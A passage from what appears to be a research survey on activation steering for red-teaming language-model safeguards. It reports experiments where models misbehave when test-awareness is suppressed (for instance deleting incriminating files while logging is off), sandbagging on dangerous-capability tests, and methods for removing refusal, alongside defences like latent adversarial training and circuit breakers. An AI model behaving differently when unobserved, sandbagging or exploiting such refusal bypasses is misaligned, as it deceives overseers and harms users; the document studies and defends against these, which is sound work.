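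Mishra and colleagues reply that steering and examples cannot be equivalent, because steering leads to internal states that no examples reproduce. This conflicts less than it seems to with the position of Bigelow and colleagues, who fit the probabilities of answers, since two quite different activations can give the same probability. The two groups would disagree over the narrower claim that examples and steering shift activations along the same direction. The total distances that Mishra and colleagues measured don't test that claim, for the reason given above.

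### Three questions about an internal finding

When an internal search returns an intervention that defeats a safeguard, "could a prompt do this?" can mean three things.

- **Is the state reachable?** Almost surely not, at least in exact arithmetic. The answer is the same for every intervention, so it says nothing about this one.
- **Is a nearby state reachable?** This depends on the intervention and on what counts as near. A sensible standard is whether the later layers respond in the same way.
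- **Is the behaviour reachable?** Some prompt may produce it through quite different activations, so a negative answer about nearby states doesn't settle this.

To investigate nearby states, a tester can first weaken the intervention until it stops working. If steering with a feature defeats refusal at strength 4 as well as at strength 10, a prompt only has to reproduce the effect of the weaker version. The tester can then search for prompts that move the activation in the same direction by that amount, ignoring differences that don't affect refusal, and check whether the model complies.

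For a closed model, the behaviour is what matters to users, and one working prompt is enough to show that prompting can produce it, whatever the activations look like. A failed prompt search is reassuring only if its attacks were strong. Six automated attacks together found less than a seventh of what people found by talking to the hardened Llama model.

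## What has steering revealed beyond failures to refuse?

A failure to refuse is visible in a single answer, but other failures may never appear in testing because a model can behave well whenever it detects a test. Prompt search is poorly suited to finding these failures, since every prompt it tries is part of a test. With steering, researchers can suppress the activation patterns that seem to mark a situation as a test, then check whether the good behaviour continues.

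### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested, a recognition researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for the model, describes a steering experiment on this question. The researchers selected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness:

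- Four were SAE features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour as training went on. One had the label "fake or suspicious content".
- Six were features that the researchers found by less systematic means, such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test. One was "living in a simulation or dream".
- Four were differences between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real".

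People chose the directions, although four came from comparing stages of training. The researchers steered against each direction at every token while the model worked through 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that seem to offer a chance to misbehave unnoticed. In one, the model can delete incriminating files while logging is off.

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 vectors reduced these mentions. With some vectors, the model also misbehaved, usually in 5 percent of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8 to 9 percent. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent without steering.

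As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. Mentions of testing fell less, and the model never misbehaved. If they tested each feature on all 100 scenarios, that is zero cases in 1,000, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. The control is weaker for the four prompt-pair vectors because the researchers did not standardise their lengths. They also tuned the steering strengths by hand to get the largest visible effects without breaking the output, so the highest rates may slightly overstate the method's effect.

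The effect depended heavily on the test. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases), while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40 percent. On a test of financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour stayed at zero. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often in the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains part of the model's improvement during training, but not all of it.

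The steered model's behaviour doesn't look much like a concealed plan. In the published example of file deletion, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that steering either made the model take every available action or somewhat degraded its reasoning. In longer simulated conversations, the extra misbehaviour came from the model going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, not from pursuing its own goals.

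### What the 2026 system cards add

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a wider set of tests, including deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card's finding of modest increases in misbehaviour, mainly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic also suggests in the card an innocent explanation, that asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Mowshowitz says this should not be so difficult to check.

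The experiment on Claude Mythos Preview had a more closely matched control. Anthropic used three vectors, for awareness of testing, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. An automated pipeline generated the contrasting prompts, but people still specified the concepts. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences with a similar structure and no bearing on safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. The researchers put the vectors on a common scale and steered at roughly the greatest strength that left the output intact.

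Misbehaviour rose moderately, though it stayed below the unsteered rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The largest increase was again in cooperation with misuse. Scores for deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The control vectors had smaller or non-significant effects. (These experiments used an early version of the model.)

A feature for "fake or suspicious content" should be useful against real fraud too, so a model without it might simply be more gullible. If this innocent explanation were right, we would expect the model to cooperate more with misuse but show little extra deception.

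Later system cards seem to rely more on reading activations than on changing them. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The white-box section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on a network that translates activations into text, and reports no steering. In some cases, the model internally treated its environment as fake and the request as a test of refusal, but still complied.

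Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. They show more signs of evaluation awareness than their predecessors. A judge found internal signs of it connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) objects that the card barely estimates the size of the effect on behaviour, or even its direction. The objection is fair, because counting the transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice doesn't show whether it made the choice better or worse.

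Experiments with prompts alone suggest that awareness of being tested can make a model's behaviour better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick test, which its author calls very tentative, that added one line to a honeypot stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its performance in opposite directions. If this holds more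 widely, what a model thinks a test is about may matter most, and suppressing a general "this is a test" vector may miss it.

### Features that drive broad misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It is a useful test case for internal search because the misbehaviour is already known and the task is to find which features cause it.

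In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI looked for such features. Their dictionary typically has about two million features, so steering with each one and judging the answers would be impractical. An earlier method steered only with the features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one, but a feature can become more active without causing the misalignment.

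Their alternative uses gradients to estimate each feature's causal effect. For a given answer, it approximates how much less likely that answer would become if the feature returned to its average level:

attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. Suppose feature A is 4 units above its average and the gradient along it is −0.5. Its attribution is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Feature B has a steeper gradient, −3, but is at its average, so its attribution is 0. B did not produce the bad answer this time, though amplifying it might well do so.

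The method then subtracts the attribution for a good answer to the same prompt. If the gradient along A for the good answer is 0.1, the attribution is −0.4, and the difference is 2.4. The method ranks features by the average of these differences over prompts. The estimate is poor where the gradient changes a lot between the actual and average levels, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the top 100 features by steering.

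One experiment compared two ways of ranking features to steer, attribution and activation difference, using 35 pairs of good and bad answers from a model trained to give inaccurate health information. Suppressing a feature in this model could reduce misbehaviour, and amplifying one in a separate, well-behaved model could cause it. In both directions, the top 100 features by attribution included a larger number of effective ones than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. Random features served as the baseline, though it is unclear from the write-up whether the interventions on them were the same size as those on the ranked features.

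The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases. It was most active on heated political argument, and amplifying it made the model's writing provocative and often violent. Amplifying it also raised misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable endorsement by 40 percent, larger increases than for any other feature in either top 100. People supplied the pairs of answers, but the search found a feature that someone investigating bad health advice would hardly have thought to try.

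A feature's effect can also reverse as the steering strength changes. In a Mythos Preview transcript, the model had looked for login credentials. When Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model did this less often because it more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the behaviour, but in that case the model never considered looking for credentials. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and stronger amplification led to refusal. A search that tries one strength in one direction could therefore discard a feature that matters.

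### Steering further than training went

Cao and colleagues computed their misalignment vector by subtracting a model's activations before training on insecure code from its activations afterward and averaging the differences. People chose the training data but did not specify the vector's direction. The table shows the percentage of 313 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

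| Model | Before training | After training | Untrained but steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.00 | 11.50 | 18.21 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.32 | 13.42 | 19.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.00 | 19.81 | 23.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.60 | 21.73 | 57.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.88 | 1.92 | 11.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24 | 0.64 | 20.45 |

In Gemma and Llama, steering led to more harmful answers than the training it was derived from. On one set of requests, training slightly reduced the number of harmful answers, but steering along the change that training had made greatly increased it. On a second set, training raised both models' rates a little and steering raised them much further. This is probably because Cao and colleagues multiplied the change by three, which pushes the activations well past the point that training reached.

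A separate test on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model varied the steering strength. Adding the difference at its natural size produced one harmful answer in 313, while adding it at 2.5 times that size raised the rate to 37 percent. At five times the natural size, the rate fell to zero, but only because almost nothing the model wrote was coherent.

As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector the same way from a model trained on secure code. Steering with it produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the responses were coherent, so the content of the training data probably matters. But they used the same multiplier for both vectors without matching their lengths, and a shorter vector would do less damage simply because it is shorter. Oddly, the model trained on secure code answered 9.9 percent of the requests harmfully, so a harmless steering vector doesn't show that the training behind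 it was harmless.

### Recovering hidden ability

A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic looked for this in 500 Mythos 5.1 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grader model scored none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This check could miss underperformance that leaves no visible signs in the text.

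An intervention could test for sandbagging more directly. Adding random noise to a model's weights or activations should lower its score if it is performing at full ability. If it is sandbagging, the noise might disrupt the mechanism suppressing its performance before it disrupts the underlying knowledge. For example, two models might take a test with four options per question, and noise might lower one score from 70 to 64 percent but raise the other from 30 to 50 percent. Noise cannot add knowledge, so the second model probably had more knowledge than its original score reflected.

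The score must also rise above chance to show that noise has recovered hidden knowledge. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that deliberately picks wrong answers might score 5 percent, and noise that only randomised its choices would raise that to 25 percent. A score far below chance is still suspicious in itself. If noise fails to raise the score, that is weak evidence of honesty, because noise may destroy an ability before revealing it.

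In a related case, Che and colleagues tampered with models that had been trained to forget biology, and most of them regained the knowledge. These models were not underperforming strategically. Some of the attacks trained the model on biology texts, which could have taught it new material as well as recovering what it already knew. A fair control would give the same brief training to a model that never learned the subject and check that its score stays near chance.

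### Did steering uncover a disposition or create one?

Although noise can hardly create correct answers to hard questions, steering can easily create misbehaviour. The well-behaved model in OpenAI's experiments misbehaved once the researchers amplified the provocative feature, but that is no reason to think it had a hidden tendency to misbehave. Researchers need evidence from the model without steering to show such a tendency in any model.

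The comparison with random vectors of equal size shows that the effect isn't due to general disturbance, but the steering vector might still mix recognition of tests with something else, such as ethical restraint. Anthropic accepts that this could explain the Sonnet 4.5 result, but considers it less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. Evaluation awareness might also just remind the model of its ethical principles. In that case, the model would really be disposed to act less carefully without the reminder, but it wouldn't be acting deceptively.

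One useful check is whether the steered feature is also active when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic sampled 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four evaluation-awareness features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The evidence is better for some destructive actions by Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that steering towards positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. In unsteered transcripts, the same positive-emotion vectors were more active just before a destructive action than before a pause to think.

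The size of the intervention also matters, because steering can lower evaluation awareness too far. Its absence is normal in ordinary use. In 465 transcripts of internal coding work with Mythos Preview, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed internal signs of it. But if the activation along a test-awareness vector is 3 in tests and 0 in real use, subtracting 5 gives −2, a level the model may never reach in either setting. Setting the activation to 0 would imitate real use more closely, so misbehaviour at that level would be stronger evidence than misbehaviour at −2.

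Researchers can also practise steering on models whose dispositions they know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation. Steering should bring out the trained behaviour in these models without changing the behaviour of a second group that acts the same whether or not it is being evaluated. If a method makes both groups misbehave, researchers cannot use it to tell them apart.

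For a released model, the most direct evidence of whether steering revealed or created a behaviour is how the unsteered model acts in realistic situations that it doesn't treat as tests. If a steered model deletes files in 8 percent of honeypots, and the unsteered model never does so in several hundred convincing versions of the same scenario, steering probably created most of the behaviour. If the unsteered model deletes them at a similar rate, it already had the disposition, and the original honeypots were too easy to recognise.

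## How far can a finding and its explanation be trusted?

An internal search usually ends with the claims that an intervention made a safeguard fail and that a named feature explains why. Either claim can be wrong on its own. The judge may have mistaken a harmless reply for a harmful one, or the failure may be real but have nothing to do with the feature's description.

### Finding the judge's mistakes

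Suppose a search tries 1,000 interventions that have no effect on a safeguard, and a judge labels one reply from each. If the judge wrongly labels 2 percent of harmless replies as harmful, the search will report about 20 failures, all of them false. If instead 10 of the 1,000 interventions defeat the safeguard, and the judge labels their replies correctly, the search will report about 30 failures, two thirds of them false.

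Judge errors do more harm when a search learns from the judge's scores, because a judge reliably misclassifies some kinds of text and the search can learn to produce them. Suppose intervention A draws harmful answers to 10 percent of requests. Intervention B only turns refusals into moral warnings, but the judge misclassifies these as compliance 60 percent of the time. The judge scores A at 0.1 and B at 0.6, so training favours B. Repeating the test with the same judge will reproduce the error.

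Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the 7.66-point gain on HarmBench in Control Reinforcement Learning partly reflects optimisation against the refusal classifier, which served as both reward and test. They offer the partial reassurance that random features, which were not optimised against the classifier, gained much less, but a policy that exploited the classifier would also beat random features. It is more reassuring that the most-active rule, which involves no training, did almost as well as the learned policy. Exploiting the classifier therefore probably accounts for little of the gain, although the classifier could still misjudge steered answers in general.

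A gain can also mislead even when the scoring is correct. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the unsteered model often replied with an asterisk or a blank space, which counted as wrong. In a matched comparison, restricting the model to the four permitted letters raised its accuracy from 51.5 to 55.19 percent. The learned policy reached 55.55 percent, so nearly all of its improvement came from answering in the right format.

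### How to check a finding

The first remedy is a second judge that was not used in the search. If it is also wrong 2 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, it will pass only 0.4 of the 20 false discoveries on average. If it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, it will pass about 10. Two classifiers trained on similar data may well share mistakes, so people should also read a sample of the replies. If they read 50 reported failures and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

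Human checks can also reveal that the judge is too strict. *Steering LLMs?* describes replies that fully matched the intended topic but got a zero from a benchmark's automated judge. In a red-teaming search, such errors would hide real failures.

A coherence test removes interventions that merely break the model. A good example is the scoring in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean:

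score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A red-teaming version could replace the concept rating with a rating of whether the reply gives real help with the harmful request.

The choice of test can greatly change the result. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) steered a model into refusing requests it normally answered, then looked for a further change that would bring the answers back. On one set of 43 requests, the model stopped refusing every time, but only 19 replies were close to its normal answer, or 14 by a stricter standard. In two test cases the researchers inspected for another set of features, the supposed normal answers were mostly repeated punctuation or tokens. A phrase-matching detector had accepted them because they contained no refusal.

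Controls show whether the chosen direction matters. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct models that had missed emergencies in descriptions of patients. Steering with relevant medical concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses, while steering with random concepts corrected 26. Both kinds of steering also spoiled more than half of the answers that had been right. In a second model, a direction computed from correct and missed cases fixed 5 of 79 misses at one strength, and a random direction fixed 7.

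Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) therefore matched groups of features by the expected change in the model's output, then checked whether the actual changes matched. In some comparisons they didn't, so part of the difference between those groups may come from the size of the change. Duan also corrected for the number of comparisons, which matters even more for a search that makes thousands.

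Finally, an intervention needs to be tested on requests that the search didn't use. Suppose the search tries each of its 1,000 useless interventions on 100 requests, with the same 2 percent error rate. The average intervention will appear to work twice, but by luck about 50 will appear to work at least five times, and one will probably appear to work eight times. On 100 new requests, that one should appear to work only about twice. Testing on new requests reveals this kind of luck, but it doesn't reveal a style of reply that the judge always gets wrong, so a second judge is still needed.

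### Do features make good handles?

A finding that passes these checks still needs an explanation. If a feature's description explains its effect, amplifying the feature should push the model towards the described behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that SAE features did this poorly. Their average score was 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.239 for difference-of-means directions, 0.615 for a light form of fine-tuning and 0.894 for prompting the model.

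The prompting result matters less for red-teaming, because a model trained to follow instructions will readily mention baseball when asked, while a safeguard is meant to stop it from complying with certain requests. The comparison with difference of means is more relevant, since the standard attack on refusal also uses that method.

Later work found that much of the weakness came from choosing the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output. They start with the words that a feature's direction favours most strongly. The input score measures how well these words match the texts that activate the feature. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes them:

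output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

P is the highest probability of any of these words, reduced slightly if they all rank low in the vocabulary. If amplifying a feature raises P from 0.001 to 0.3, its output score is 0.299. Features with high input scores steered relatively poorly, even when they looked relevant. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times better, enough to match existing supervised methods. The experiments tested only one feature at a time in Google's Gemma 2 models.

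Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tried another way of selecting features. They amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next word rose or fell. The table gives average steering scores out of 2, scored as in *AxBench*.

| Selection of features | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
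| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| By output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| By change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues evaluated several groups of features for each dictionary and kept the best, which may inflate the scores in the last row of the table. They also describe their method as 52.52 percent better than selection by output score, but they got that figure by subtracting one percentage gain over no selection from another. Comparing the two methods' scores in the table directly gives an average advantage of about 30 percent.

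They then tested whether dictionaries with more interpretable features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs and measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict, from a feature's description, which texts would activate it. Before they selected features, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, so the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. After they selected features by change in confidence, the correlation fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A dictionary's interpretability score is therefore a poor guide to how well its best features steer. Because the comparison is between whole dictionaries, it doesn't show that those features are individually hard to interpret.

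Better feature labels also improve steering. *Steering LLMs?* matched features to the topic tags that users had given to forum posts, instead of using descriptions written by a language model. Steering with the 50 best matches came close to the fine-tuning score on *AxBench*, though still below prompting. Some failures of SAE steering may therefore come from poor labels. But this result covers only a few well-matched features for common topics, while a search for safeguard failures has to draw on the whole dictionary.

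A feature's activity alone is a weak reason to choose it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. In the medical experiment, Basu and colleagues identified 3,695 features associated with emergencies. Holding the top 20 at the levels typical of correct answers fixed none of the 79 misses and made none of the 65 correct answers wrong. Their dictionary was probably poor, since they trained it on only 400 cases and an average of 1,455 features were active on each token.

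A feature that seems to have no effect may also need a stronger intervention. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that didn't respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7 percent at layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter model to 46 percent at layer 36.

### Can side effects be predicted?

A description also suggests that a feature has much the same effect in every text. Duan tested this with 300 features in each of four models. One measure, stability, is the average cosine, ignoring sign, between a feature's effect on the output in one text and its average effect over many texts. A stability of 1 means the feature's effects always lie along the same line. Another measure is the number of other features that change in a later layer, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

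Duan then predicted both measures from information available before steering, such as how close other features' directions are to the feature's own. These predictions beat simpler ones based on how often or how strongly a feature is active. In GPT-2 small, features predicted to be clean had a stability of 0.610 on new texts, compared with 0.538 for those predicted to be messy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two groups were almost equally stable (0.220 and 0.212), but the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features for the same effect. The best predictor varied from model to model.

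The low stability in Llama is a warning about explanations, because even the supposedly clean features had quite different effects in different texts. (Duan added the vector at a single token and a fixed, fairly low strength, so longer or stronger steering might behave differently.)

A red-teamer could use such predictions to start with features that disturb few others, since a success with one of them should be easier to interpret. Skipping the rest would be risky, because features that disturb many others may be especially likely to interfere with refusal, and Duan's experiments didn't test safeguards.

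### Suppressed behaviour can return

Researchers often test an explanation by clamping a feature (holding it at a fixed value) and checking whether the behaviour stops. Cui and colleagues show that the behaviour can stop even when the model has other ways to produce it. In four kinds of experiment, they clamped features to stop a behaviour, then found small further changes to the activations that often restored it while the clamped features stayed close to their fixed values.

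In a test of biology knowledge, clamping turned 91 correct answers into wrong ones, and the additional changes restored 90 of them. In the main refusal experiment, the model stopped refusing in 23 of 24 cases, and 15 of the replies were close to its normal answer. Clamping more refusal features didn't prevent this, and with one of the broader sets the model still stopped refusing in 42 of 45 cases.

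These changes came from an optimiser with full access to the model, so the experiments don't show that suppressed behaviour returns by itself. A powerful optimiser might even make the model give an answer it would never otherwise give. A useful control would be to optimise for an unrelated text of the same length. If the optimiser produced that text just as easily, its success would be better evidence of its own power than of a hidden second route. Even so, the results are a concrete reason to take seriously Joshi and colleagues' warning that a successful intervention doesn't rule out other routes.

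### What the dictionary leaves out

Cui and colleagues also traced the restored answers in the refusal experiment mostly to the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding back only that part worked nearly as well as the full change, while changes to the SAE's features had little effect. A log of features would therefore have missed most of what restored the answers.

The toy dictionary from earlier shows how a search can miss a direction. If the dictionary held only "legal language" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "French text" (0, 0, 1), no combination could move an activation along (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to both. If the safeguard failed only along that direction, the search would never find the failure. Real dictionaries have more features than an activation has numbers, so some combination can usually produce any direction. But that combination may need thousands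 of features, and a search that amplifies one or two at a time will not reach it.

*Steering LLMs?* cites a result that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so training a second SAE gives a partial check. If a search through the second SAE's features finds the same kind of failure under a different label, the failure is probably real but the first label is doubtful. Random directions and directions found by gradient descent can cover some of what both SAEs miss.

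### What a named feature is still good for

An SAE search records exactly which feature it changed at each token. A tester can remove these changes one at a time, or, as Cho and colleagues did, compare answers that begin identically and then diverge when the policy chooses different features. This comparison narrows down where a choice made the difference.

The record of an intervention and its result is more reliable than the feature labels in it, which may not predict the result. In one arithmetic problem about speed, amplifying a feature labelled "emotional relationships" led to the right calculation, while amplifying a feature labelled "claims and benefits" in another layer led to a wrong one.

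A label is still useful as a hypothesis because it suggests experiments, which a random direction that works equally well does not. Suppose a search finds that "brand identity", one of the features that weakened refusal in earlier experiments, defeats a safeguard. If the label explains the failure, prompts about brands that strongly activate the feature should weaken refusal more than equally long prompts about something else. A direction built from the difference between texts about brands and other texts should also weaken refusal, and more than a random direction with a similar overall effect on the output. If neither happens, the tester should keep the vector as a demonstrated weakness but drop the label.

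## Can the findings be used to repair safeguards?

A confirmed internal failure consists of a request, a change to the activations and the harmful answer that followed. A developer can turn it into a training example by pairing the request with the answer the model should have given, such as a refusal. The developer then runs the model with the change in place and adjusts the weights until the model gives the right answer anyway. The developer doesn't apply the change once the model is in use, but hopes the model will also resist prompts that have a similar internal effect.

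A stored activation change soon goes out of date, because training alters the weights and so shifts the activations the change was designed for. Methods that train against such changes therefore compute new ones as training proceeds.

### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, alternate between finding a harmful change and training against it. The objective is

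minimise over θ: the sum over i of [ the maximum over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ],
subject to: ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

- xᵢ is a training input, and yᵢ is the desired output.
- f is the part of the model before the intervention, g is the part after it, and θ stands for the weights of both.
- δᵢ is the change to the activations f(xᵢ), and ε is the largest size it may have.
- L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired output a low probability.

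The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the δᵢ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss with that δᵢ held fixed. Suppose the activations have two numbers, ε is 0.5, and the loss rises at a rate of 3 along the first number and 4 along the second. The worst change is then about (0.3, 0.4), which raises the loss by 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.5. The change (0.4, −0.3) has the same size but barely changes the loss. In practice the program takes several small steps, since these rates vary as the activations change.

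Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against unforeseen inputs, not against people who can alter activations. They tested image and text models on new attacks and on trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in the training data, but not on jailbreaks. Changing inner activations during training usually worked better than changing the input or adding random noise, but the advantage varied. For new attacks on an image classifier, it improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by 68 percent more than input changes did. For a text classifier, the difference was about 1 percent.

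*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trains models to behave safely even when their internal activations are perturbed. The method searches for the perturbation that makes a specific harmful answer most likely, rather than any perturbation that makes the good answer unlikely. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of a gradient-guided prompt search fell from 19.7 percent to 3.9 percent with ordinary refusal training and to 0.9 percent with the full method. For an attacker model that rewrites prompts, the success rate rose from 8.9 percent to 14.3 percent with refusal training but fell to 3.3 percent with the full method. The full method also perturbed the model's input vectors, so the improvement may not come entirely from perturbing the inner layers.

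The model seemed to lose little of its usefulness. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent, and it still answered nearly all harmless requests. However, Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand, as did the skilled testers mentioned earlier.

The method doesn't need the prompt that causes a failure, which may be its most useful property for repair. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted triggers and trained them without using the triggers. Ordinary preference training barely helped, and in one case it strengthened the trigger's effect. Adding latent perturbations to the training made the models behave far better when the trigger appeared. The developers still had to know roughly what the bad behaviour looked like.

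### Training with the refusal direction removed

Searching for the worst change at every training step takes a lot of computation. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replace the search with a change already known to be harmful. They remove the refusal direction on some of the harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway, recomputing the direction every few steps. This needs roughly a tenth of the computation of latent adversarial training.

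The researchers had some reason to expect this to help against prompt attacks. Successful jailbreaks from four kinds of prompt attack shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

The table gives compliance rates in percent for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three judges.

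| Further training | Gradient-guided prompt search | Attacker model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| Training with the direction removed | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

Neither method is better against both prompt attacks. The comparison is also imprecise, because the model in the third row is a public one from Sheshadri and colleagues, while Yu and colleagues trained the others themselves.

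Training with the direction removed lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.9 to 65.2 and its conversation score from 7.24 to 6.98 out of 10. On Mistral 7B, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 88.4 percent. Ordinary refusal training produced the same drop, so removing the direction probably wasn't the cause. Some of the prompts that still worked led Llama to reply in another language or in slang, unlike the harmless requests the researchers used to compute the direction.

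### Representation rerouting

A model can also learn to stop producing harmful text after refusal has failed. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do this by comparing the model's activations during training, a′, with those of a frozen copy of the original, a:

loss on harmful text = max(0, cosine of a and a′)
loss on harmless text = ‖a − a′‖

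If a is (3, 4), the first loss is 1 when a′ is also (3, 4) and 0 when a′ is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to a. Training therefore moves the activations for harmful text away from the ones that would let the model continue it, and the output often becomes incoherent. The second loss keeps the activations for other text in place.

This method needs examples of harmful answers but not examples of attacks. Harmful answers are hard to get from a model that refuses well. Zou and colleagues worked around this partly by training on harmful answers without the requests. An internal search could supply harmful answers in the model's own words.

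On Llama 3 8B, average compliance over nine attacks and a plain request fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent. When the model was steered against refusal, compliance fell from 91.2 to 8.7 percent. General test scores fell by less than 1 percent, but needless refusals in a sample of real user conversations rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent, which could easily be the most important drawback for a widely used assistant.

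Later tests were less favourable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that the original tests had overestimated robustness to attacks on the input vectors. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reported that 54.2 percent of automated multi-turn attempts succeeded against the rerouted Llama model, only slightly fewer than against the original. The exact figure is uncertain because the automated scorer's results sometimes differed from the researchers' judgements of what counted as success. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

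### Defences that act while the model runs

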